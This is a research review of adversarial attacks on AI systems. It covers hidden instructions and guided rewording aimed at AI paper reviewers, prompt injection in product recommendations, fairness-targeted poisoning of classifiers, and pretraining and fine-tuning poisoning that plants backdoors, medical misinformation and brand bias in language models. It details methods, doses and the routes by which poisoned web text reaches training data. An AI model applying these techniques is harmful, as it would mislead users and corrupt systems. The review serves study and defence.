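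The large effect on Gemini is convincing, but the small one on GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret. Papers that score low partly by bad luck tend to score higher on a second reading, even if unchanged. Li and colleagues compared human reviews, AI reviews of the original papers and AI reviews of the altered papers. A second AI review of each original paper would have shown how many scores rise without a planted instruction.

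A model that resists hidden instructions in one task can evidently still follow them in another. In product search, hidden instructions almost never worked on recent models, and Gemini 3 Flash followed them 2.3% of the time. But when they appeared in a paper, Gemini 3 Flash raised most low scores. It isn't clear why, because the tasks, the wording and the way of hiding the text all differed.

#### Better scores without instructions

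Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's scores by changing only how a paper is worded. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used models to reword the abstracts of 128 unaccepted papers for each of five conferences, with the AI reviewer's scores guiding each new version. On the ICLR conference's ten-point scale, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model did the rewording, compared with 4.6 for ordinary paraphrasing. Human judges found that the guided versions kept the original meaning about as well as the ordinary paraphrases did.

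The gains partly transferred to other reviewers. The papers' average score, across conferences with different scales, was 2.7 before the rewording. It rose to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the AI reviewer that had guided the rewording, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with other reviewers. Keeping the reviewing model secret would therefore reduce the advantage but not remove it.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that changing a paper's presentation but not its science raised scores by an average of 1.21 points and succeeded in 75.1% of attempts across three models. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewriting only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, could substantially improve its AI reviews.

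Some of this may not count as manipulation. Human reviewers also prefer clear writing, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) points out that authors can raise their scores with an AI rewrite without breaking any current conference rule. But organisers reject a paper if they find a hidden instruction in it. The clearest sign of a problem is the gap between guided and ordinary paraphrasing in Kaneko's experiment, because human judges saw little difference in quality between them.

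Text that arrives later in the review process can also raise a score. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 review 100 papers, then answered each review with a confident reply that disputed its criticisms without evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.65 points on GPT 5.1 and 0.42 on Gemini 2.5, and no score fell. Part of the rise may come simply from asking for a second score, a possibility that a neutral reply would have tested.

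Slanted background material had a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues gave the reviewers summaries that described a paper's research field as either flourishing or stagnant. The favourable summary raised Gemini's scores by 0.16 points but had no reliable effect on GPT's. The unfavourable one lowered GPT's scores by 0.31 points but had no reliable effect on Gemini's. Unlike planted claims about the paper itself, claims about its field didn't consistently help or hurt it.

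### From the experiment to a user

Most of these experiments measure one link in a chain. Roughly, the chance that planted text misleads a user is

*P*(the text reaches the model) × *P*(the answer favours the planted party, if it does) × *P*(the user accepts the answer, if it does).

The experiments usually ensure that the model reads the planted text, measure how often the text then changes the answer as intended, and leave out whether users accept that answer. If a page reached the model in 5% of searches, worked 40% of the time when it did, and half of users accepted the answer, it would mislead users in 1% of searches. These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack that succeeds 40% of the time in the laboratory could mislead users far less often in practice.

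A planted page has no effect if the search engine never returns it. Caville and colleagues cite research in which attacks that worked when the text was given directly to a model failed when it had to get through retrieval and ranking. Rank also matters, at least when only one page is altered. Luo and Chen found that such a page could mislead the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but in any lower place it worked only 1% to 4% of the time on average. But an attacker may not need to own a popular site to get text into first place. In over half of Luo and Chen's searches, the first result was a forum, blog or similar page where anyone with an account can write.

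**Competing attackers.** Nearly every experiment has one attacker and many passive rivals. In a real market, several hotels might plant claims at once, and only one can come first. Caville and colleagues note earlier evidence that one seller's gains may not last when several sellers optimise their pages. Competition would make the winner harder to predict, but businesses that planted nothing could still be ranked unfairly low.

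Companies can add defences around a model, but those tested so far are unreliable. Luo and Chen told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands, which increased the rate of invented recommendations by 10.5 percentage points on average and by at least 30 points on Gemini 3 Flash. A different warning from Chen and colleagues, about checking sources and spotting instructions, lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 31.4% to 24.6%. A stricter filter, which required a brand to appear on at least four of the ten pages, caught 90% of the invented recommendations but also discarded 63% of the legitimate ones.

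Detecting promotional text has similar trade-offs. Nimase and colleagues combined a list of suspicious phrases with an AI judge. Together these flagged 10% of the original descriptions, yet the strongest attack still kept 0.08 of its 0.18 gain. None of the attackers had tried to evade the judge, so one who did might keep more.

**Users who check.** No human users took part in the recommendation experiments, but there is reason to expect that some would notice an attack. Chen and colleagues had another AI model rate the credibility of answers without knowing whether an attack had taken place. Answers from failed attacks averaged 0.79 out of 1, and those from successful attacks averaged 0.39. But an AI rating is only a rough guide to what a person would think, and some altered answers leave out the clues a person would need. In one of Caville and colleagues' trials, Sonnet 5 ranked a tour company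 second and attributed a made-up review statistic to the company's own marketing. Two attempts later, it ranked the company first and stated the same statistic as fact. Luo and Chen found that models also added support that was not in the altered pages, such as praise from online communities.

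## Experiments on poisoned classifiers: which people bear the errors

Poisoning can make a classifier treat one group of people much worse than another, but in most experiments this happened because the attacker aimed for it. Attacks designed only to lower accuracy widened the gap between groups much less. Most of these experiments use classifiers that sort people based on tabular personal data, for example into good and bad credit risks, and measure the damage with definitions from research on algorithmic fairness.

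### Measuring the gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 people in each group would repay. The lender approves 45 of the men who would repay and 10 of the men who wouldn't. It approves 30 of the women who would repay and 5 of the women who wouldn't.

| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Approval rates | 55% − 35% = 20 points |
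| Disparate impact ratio | The same rates, as a ratio | 35 / 55 = 0.64 |
| Equal opportunity gap | Approval rates among people who would repay | 90% − 60% = 30 points |
| Equalised odds gap | The larger of the gaps among people who would repay and people who wouldn't | The larger of 30 and 10 = 30 points |
| Average odds difference | The average of those two gaps | (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points |

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed 0.8 as the lowest acceptable disparate impact ratio, so this lender would fail.

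Only the last three measures depend on the lender's mistakes. If 70% of men and 50% of women would repay, a lender that approved exactly those applicants would make no errors but still have a demographic parity gap of 20 points. A wider equalised odds gap is therefore better evidence of unequal error than a wider demographic parity gap.

### Attacks designed to widen the gap

Solans and colleagues' attack makes a model favour an advantaged group over a disadvantaged one. They tested it on artificial datasets of 2,000 people and on COMPAS, which contains records on 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida. A classifier trained on COMPAS predicts whether someone will be rearrested within two years.

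On the artificial data, poisoning widened the gap in every setting and moderately reduced accuracy. The effect was larger when the clean data already separated the two groups. Most of the change came from more undeserved approvals in the advantaged group. Wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group fell, though by less. On COMPAS, the attack increased both the disadvantaged group's wrongful refusals and the advantaged group's undeserved approvals.

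The attack also worked without access to the target model or its training data. Solans and colleagues prepared poisoned records on a surrogate, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on similar data. The gap on COMPAS again widened, and accuracy fell less. Above about 20% poison, the results became erratic and accuracy fell enough for an operator to notice. Records prepared on logistic regression also transferred well to support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. Solans and colleagues plot these effects without giving exact figures.

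Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tested two other methods. Their influence attack adds a term to the attacker's objective that ties a person's group to their distance from the decision boundary:

(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) *d*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, *z̄* is the average of *z*, and *d* is the distance from the boundary, positive on the approval side. If the groups are equally large, and the advantaged group averages 0.5 units on the approval side while the other averages 0.5 units on the rejection side, the term is 0.25. If both groups have the same average distance, it is zero. Researchers introduced this term to train fair classifiers by keeping it small, whereas the attack makes it large. A weight, λ, sets how much the attacker cares about increasing the term compared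 with causing errors of any kind.

The anchoring attack is simpler and doesn't need gradients. The attacker picks a member of the disadvantaged group with a good label and adds nearly identical records with a bad label. For the advantaged group, the attacker does the reverse. One version picks the person at random, and another picks someone with many similar neighbours so that the false records affect as many people as possible.

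Mehrabi and colleagues compared men and women in COMPAS, a set of German credit records, and a survey used to predict whether someone had ever taken cocaine. The amount of poisoned data ranged from a tenth of the amount of clean data to an equal amount. In the plotted curves, both the influence and anchoring attacks generally widened the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, the influence attack most. Depending on λ, the influence attack can also severely reduce accuracy, while anchoring usually reduces it less.

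Other researchers had mixed success in repeating the work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce it from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. In a report of the same title, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) confirmed most of the claims, including that both attacks affect fairness. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) published a third attempt, described in its title as a failed replication. The finding that these attacks can widen a gap is therefore better supported than any ranking of the methods.

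### Attacks aimed only at accuracy

Both original experiments included a control, an attack designed to cause as many errors as possible regardless of group. On COMPAS, Solans and colleagues found that this control affected fairness much less than their own attack did. Mehrabi and colleagues found that their control was very good at reducing accuracy but not at widening the gaps between men and women.

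The influence attack allows a closer comparison because changing λ changes only the attacker's aim. At low values of λ, it behaved much like the accuracy-only attack. As λ rose, the gaps generally grew. Nalmpantis and colleagues also reversed the sign of λ to reduce a bias already present in the data. So the attacker's objective largely determines whether this kind of poisoning widens or narrows a gap.

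A gap compares two groups, so it can stay the same while the model gets much worse for both. If poisoning raises the error rate by 20 points for both men and women, the difference between their error rates does not change. A model so damaged that it rejects everyone has no gap on most of these measures.

An attack aimed at accuracy can still produce unequal error by accident. The controls cover a few methods on small datasets, and "much less" could still mean some effect. They show that we can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether the gap in error between groups has widened.

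### A stronger attack and its cost

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tried to produce a classifier whose answer depends only on a person's group. It would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps would both reach their maximum of 100 percentage points.

They proved that enough poison can always do this to a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The poisoned records make group membership match the label almost perfectly and make every other feature useless for predicting the label. As the attacker adds more records, the evidence from group membership eventually outweighs everything else.

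The practical version of the attack works in rounds. In each round, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the data so far and uses it to find people whose predicted outcome goes against the pattern the attacker wants. The attacker then adds copies of their records to the data, with the label changed to fit the pattern.

Chan and Tong tested this on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, again comparing men and women. The table averages their results across the datasets when the attacker added one poisoned record for every clean one. It also includes random anchoring for comparison, using the set of poisoned records, out of 100 candidates, that produced the widest gaps on separate data.

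| Classifier | New attack: parity gap | New attack: accuracy | Anchoring: parity gap | Anchoring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +78 points | −25 points | +46 points | −11 points |
| Decision tree | +66 | −24 | −2 | −8 |
| Naive Bayes | +61 | −41 | +22 | −8 |
| Nearest neighbours | +31 | −16 | 0 | −5 |

The new attack increased the equalised odds gap by an average of 67 points across all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, compared with 25 points for anchoring. Anchoring barely changed the parity gap of the nearest-neighbour classifier, probably because that classifier copies the labels of the most similar records, so false records placed around one person change its answers only for people who resemble that person.

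With this much poison, accuracy fell by 27 points on average, more than three times as much as under anchoring, and an operator who tested the model on clean data would notice. Chan and Tong's description of the attack as stealthy, with a loss of accuracy often comparable to that of earlier methods, therefore doesn't hold at this level of poisoning. Some of the loss is unavoidable. Going by the proportions in the training data, a classifier that used only gender would be right for between 51% and 62% of people, depending on the dataset. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to settle for a smaller gap.

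### Classifiers trained to be fair

Developers can train a classifier to keep the gap between groups small, but this gives an attacker something new to exploit. In the master's thesis *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) compared ordinary logistic regression with two versions trained under a fairness constraint. Ruiz Guinazu poisoned 1%, 5% or 15% of the training data in five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit, using the method of Solans and colleagues.

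The attack had no statistically significant effect on ordinary logistic regression, even though the surrogate was the same kind of model as the target. This result conflicts with the original experiment. One likely reason is that the thesis optimised only one poisoned record per run, which probably made the attack less effective. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models are safe.

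The constrained models were more vulnerable. One limits the link between group and distance from the decision boundary, which Mehrabi and colleagues exploited. Under attack, its fairness deteriorated while its accuracy stayed stable, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The other model, which constrains the predicted probabilities directly, generally kept the gap between groups smaller but lost some accuracy.

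Ruiz Guinazu also tested an attack that changes only the recorded group. Suppose an ordinary model would approve 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. If an attacker changes the recorded gender of 100 of the approved men to female, the recorded approval rate becomes 50% for both groups (200 of 400 men and 300 of 600 women). A training method that enforces equal approval rates would then make no correction, although the true rates are still 60% and 40%. Both constrained models were most vulnerable to this attack when the constraint was tight.

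### Which groups are easiest to poison

Attackers need far less poisoned data to cause errors for some groups than for others. Jagielski and colleagues measured this with a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined groups by education, race and gender, and kept those with 10 to 100 people. For each group, they added mislabelled records of similar people, without having seen the original training data.

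When the number of false records equalled the size of the group, the error rate rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit group. The average rise was 21 points across the five worst-hit groups and 15 across the ten worst-hit. In a similar test of a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the corresponding rises were 40, 14 and 9 points.

The figures for the single worst groups probably overestimate the typical risk, because the worst of many small groups tends to be one where chance added to the damage. In the census data, doubling the poison reduced the worst-case rise from 47 points to 25. For faces, the rise was exactly 40 points at all three amounts of poison, which suggests that very few test pictures belonged to that group.

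Rose and colleagues attacked many more groups in the same census data, defined by combinations of up to three characteristics. They tried to make a linear classifier label at least half of a group's lower earners as high earners. In 1,602 of the 4,338 groups, the classifier already did this without any poison. This shows how much unequal error can exist before an attack, but the groups overlap, so it doesn't mean that the model misclassified a third of the population.

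The amount of poison needed varied widely among the other 2,736 groups. Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the amount well. Rose and colleagues found that a better predictor was how much worse a model would have to fit the clean data to misclassify the group.

Attacks were sometimes easier when a group's outcomes were more mixed. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, an attack on the lower earners was usually easier if more people with the same characteristics were high earners. The high earners' genuine records already pull the model in the direction the attacker wants. But the amount of poison needed still differed greatly between groups with a similar share of high earners.

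A group's vulnerability is hard to predict from its description. Two groups of female clerical workers differed only in the census category for relationship status, but the attack needed poison equal to 7% of the clean training data (about 1,100 records) for women listed as "not in family" and 2% (about 310) for those listed as "unmarried". The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Developers may therefore have to simulate attacks to find out which groups are at risk.

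Jagielski and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable partly because they perform unequally across groups. This is plausible, but the census results suggest that a group's error rate before an attack is a poor predictor of how much poisoned data the attacker will need.

### From benchmarks to real decisions

These experiments are good evidence that poisoning can shift errors onto a chosen group, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens outside the laboratory. The datasets are small and have long been used in fairness research. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 people, and in Chan and Tong's version, a test set of 200 contains about 64 from the smaller gender group, so the demographic parity gap has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same people removes some of that noise, but small changes on this dataset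 are still weak evidence of a real difference.

The attackers also had unusual advantages. They could add complete records with any label they liked, and they could see in the data who belonged to which group. A real lender's labels come from whether borrowers repaid, so an outsider might have to take out loans and default on them, or break into the records. Adding as many false records as a lender has real ones would be harder still. The attacks by Jagielski and colleagues are smaller and therefore more realistic in scale. In one attack, 29 false examples in a training set of about 7,000 faces raised a group's error rate by 50%.

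Chan and Tong also gave the classifier each person's gender as an input, which makes it easy for a model to learn to decide by gender. Without that input, an attacker would have to use other features that differ between men and women, and the effect would probably be weaker. Chan and Tong did not test models trained to be fair, or surrogate models that differ from the target model.

Some evidence comes from data other than tables and faces. *Reassessing Fairness* (2025) repeated an attack that adds false members to a network of linked records, such as a social network. The paper confirmed that the attack consistently made classifiers less fair but left them about as useful. It only partly supported the claim that the attack is more effective than earlier ones.

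None of these studies tested a deployed system, and the attackers they describe are hypothetical. Mehrabi and colleagues imagine someone making a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it. Solans and colleagues imagine a few malicious people answering an online survey that a developer later uses for training. They also point out that the same harm can occur without an attacker, for example if photo labellers consistently make mistakes about people with a certain skin colour. A gap between groups is therefore evidence of poisoning only if investigators can also trace it to falsified records.

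## Experiments on language models trained on poisoned text

A few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers have also planted false medical claims and brand preferences that appear without a trigger. But when this poison entered through web text, the measured effects were smaller, and in one study later training removed most of them.

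Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a large collection that comes mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings to turn it into an assistant. Anyone who publishes on the web might poison the pretraining data, but an attacker usually has to reach the people who write or supply the examples to poison the post-training data.

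### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

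Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size.

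The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

The experiment tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so it can't rule out a gradual rise in the number needed as models get larger. If the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240, 100 would still fail to backdoor any model and 250 would still backdoor them all. The training curves give finer evidence. They show that models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, though the match was closer with 500 documents than with 250.

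Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But when a single training step contained many of them, the model needed more in total, perhaps because it takes several steps to learn the switch. In another test, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the same backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the full set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

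Gibberish and unexpected German are directed errors, but neither shifts an opinion or a preference, and a user would notice either at once. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to plant, because the model only has to learn to produce incoherent text.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poison for at least 1,700 steps, the success rate of the language-switch attack slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them.

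They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to train against that behaviour. They did not test the gibberish backdoor against realistic post-training.

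In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test with a different backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which linked a trigger to a command the attacker chose. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name. After post-training, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's rate had been 92.0% after the first stage, so the later stages did not appear to weaken its backdoor. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and unpoisoned models never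 did.

The rate looks high because a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts succeeds. An agent that issued the command 8% of the time on every prompt would also score about 93%. A second trigger, a rare string of characters in the material the agent read, reached only 10.5% on the same measure.

The dose also contained about 240 times as many tokens as 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still found some effect at 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. A small dose can therefore still affect a model after full post-training, but the strong result came from a much larger one.

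The attacker's documents usually worked better when they stated the rule in ordinary prose, as in a software change note, than when they were sample dialogues with an assistant. This makes filtering harder, since a developer can't find such documents by looking for chat formatting.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attack without a trigger can affect anyone who asks about the poisoned subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used GPT-3.5 to write fake articles that contradicted accepted medicine, in the style of research papers. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100. They then replaced part of the Pile, a public collection of training text, with these articles.

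In the first experiments, fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for models with 1.3 billion parameters. TechSpot reports that these models gave more harmful answers on the targeted subjects and also on medical subjects the attack had not targeted. The researchers then tested smaller shares of fake text in models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

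At that dose, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study as reporting a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content after the researchers added about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. That could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, and the difference matters a lot.

The rate of harmful answers probably rose by 4.8 percentage points, from a little over 2% to a little over 7%, assuming that both reports describe the same model. If so, the poison roughly tripled the rate, but more than nine in ten answers were still not harmful. A relative increase of 4.8% would mean that the clean model's rate was about 6.7%, only 0.3 points below the poisoned model's. Detecting such a small gap would take tens of thousands of answers, but Alber and colleagues judged hundreds by hand.

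#### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models matched clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, which mostly consist of exam questions with a fixed set of answers. One test covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so few of its questions are likely to concern the handful that the attacker chose. Models this small probably also score close to chance on medical exams, so poisoning would not lower their scores much. The harm appeared when the models completed open-ended prompts, such as the name of a vaccine followed by the word "risks".

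A model's general quality is a poor warning sign of small doses of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse models get at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grows. They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the damage grows with the square of the share, as it did in Seddik and Seddik's simple classifier. The language models they trained followed a power law with a different exponent, so the square is only a rough guide. They measured overall quality, not any particular bias.

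#### Attempts to repair the models

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on the poisoned models. They added a warning to the prompt, supplied related abstracts from medical journals, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the rate of harmful content. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect a warning to help. The tests also used only a few hundred answers, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

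Checking the models' output worked better. The researchers extracted medical claims from each passage and compared them with a database of 416,302 known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

### Planted beliefs and product preferences

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted preferences in language models, such as favouring HP printers over Epson, and false beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each with 40 questions for training and 10 for testing. The poisoned documents were sample conversations in which the assistant always favoured the attacker's choice. Together, the documents for all 100 comparisons made up 0.1% of the training data.

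The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested for bias by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite answer. The poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the planted products and false facts after both stages. The paper plots the size of these shifts but doesn't give exact figures in the text. Beliefs were tested only at the 0.1% dose.

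Poisoning probably works partly through repetition. *Layer of Truth* (2025) compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a claim because they have heard it often. A model that learns to predict the next token is rewarded for reproducing claims that its training text repeats.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same brand comparisons at lower doses. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. Clean models chose the attacker's brand a little over half the time. The table shows how much poisoning increased that rate for the smallest and largest models.

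| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size | Share of data | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

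Before fine-tuning, the amount of poisoned text predicts the increase better than its share of the training data does. At a share of 0.001%, the large model shifted almost four times as far as the small one, but it had also been trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The three sizes in between fit the same pattern. This suggests that the 250-document finding, that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, may also hold for preferences planted without a trigger. The increase levels off at about 20 points.

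Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the large model. At the highest dose, the small model kept about 40% of its increase and the large one about 14%. The remaining 2 or 3 points could easily be noise, since the test used only 20 questions for each pair of brands. When Graf and colleagues wrote the poison without labels marking questions and answers, the effect in the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

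This conflicts with the finding that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, and the data in the earlier study may have done less to correct the bias. Neither study varied the fine-tuning data enough to show whether this caused the difference in results.

### How bias spreads to other models

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher) because the small model is cheaper to run. This is called distillation. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bias planted in the teacher reaches the student.

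Researchers added 25 poisoned examples to the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher model with 9 billion parameters. The examples were summaries of product reviews that also promoted an invented company called Gibble. The teacher then promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. A student model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's answers, did so in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned Gibble in other tasks, and models trained without the poisoned examples never promoted it.

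The 7.5-point gap between teacher and student is no larger than the variation between runs. But the student was also more biased than the teacher in three other pairings of models, by 2 to 19 points, so the amplification is probably real. A simple explanation is that the student was trained on more biased text. The teacher was trained on 25 promotional examples, while the student was trained on the teacher's answers to about 500 review questions. If 69% of those answers promoted Gibble, that is almost 350 promotional examples.

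In a second version, Chaudhari and colleagues spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher promoted Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. By the same reasoning, the student would have trained on well over 3,000 promotional answers across ten tasks, so it isn't surprising that it also promoted Gibble on new ones.

The method also worked for biases with no brand name to search for. When asked for a children's poem, a poisoned teacher model set it in the United States 76% of the time, and its student did so 89% of the time. Another pair learned to suggest meat dishes when summarising recipe reviews. The teacher did this 46.8% of the time and the student 72.4%. These biases are mild stand-ins for political slant, which the researchers' organisations did not allow them to test.

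Common checks did not reveal the promotional examples. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general knowledge tests. A filter for unnatural text would have passed the examples, because their average perplexity was lower than that of the genuine ones. An AI judge that looked for bias in general scored them about the same as clean text. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving the judge specific rules for each task, such as one that forbids a review summary from recommending other products. They did not test this defence.

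### Dose, trigger and persistence compared

The experiments measure success differently, so the table below compares the conditions under which each effect appeared rather than the sizes of the effects.

| Experiment | Dose | Trigger | After later training | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents in pretraining | A rare phrase | Not tested | Anyone whose prompt contains the phrase |
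| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning | A rare phrase | Weakened, and almost removed from one model by training against it | Anyone whose prompt contains the phrase |
| Attacker's command (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% of pretraining data, with a weaker effect at 0.0005% | A file path or a rare string | Survived three stages | Users whose agent reads the trigger |
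| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | 0.001% of pretraining data | None | No significant reduction, tested at a dose of 0.1% | People asking about the poisoned subjects, and other medical subjects at high doses |
| Beliefs and preferences (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.1% of pretraining data | None | Survived two stages | Anyone asking for a planted comparison |
| Brand preferences (Graf and colleagues) | 0.001% of pretraining data | None | Mostly lost in the larger models | Anyone asking for a planted comparison |
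| Promotion of a company (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 25 examples, 0.25% of fine-tuning data | None, but limited to one task | Passed to student models | Anyone using the model for that task |

The last four experiments are the closest to public harm, because ordinary questions produce the biased answers. In the first three, an attacker has to place the trigger in front of the model or choose one that the victim's own files will contain. A bias that needs no trigger is also harder to notice than gibberish, because a user who gets a confident recommendation for one brand has no reason to suspect poisoning.

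The largest effect without a trigger came from poisoned fine-tuning data, which is harder for an outsider to tamper with. Chaudhari and colleagues assume an attacker who recruits some of the contractors paid to write examples. They trained the teacher model on every example ten times and did no clean safety training after the poisoning. Web text is much easier to tamper with, but a bias planted there has to survive everything the developer does afterwards.

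We can't extend these results to the largest commercial models with much confidence. The 250-document experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the 2026 pretraining experiments used models of at most 4 billion. The experiments also found opposite trends with model size. After post-training, the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted was strongest in their largest model, while the preferences Graf and colleagues planted were weak in the largest model they tested. One possible reason is that clean conversations include many ordinary product questions, which can correct a planted preference, but almost never include a backdoor's trigger.

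### Getting poisoned text into the training data

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the data. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that a developer collects it. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments on public websites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web archive, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers replaced real comments in their saved copies with poisoned ones, and 71.9% survived the step that extracts text from a page. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters that an open model's developers use to select training text. The overall chance was therefore

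0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% for each page.

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could plausibly reach. But the estimate doesn't account for all of websites' protections against spam, and other developers use different filters. Text in automated advertisements, by contrast, almost never reaches the training data, because it loads after the page and is missing from the saved copy.

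Wikipedia is a more concentrated target. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of its text by making edits just before a snapshot. That would be about 0.27% of one open pretraining collection, more than any pretraining dose in the table.

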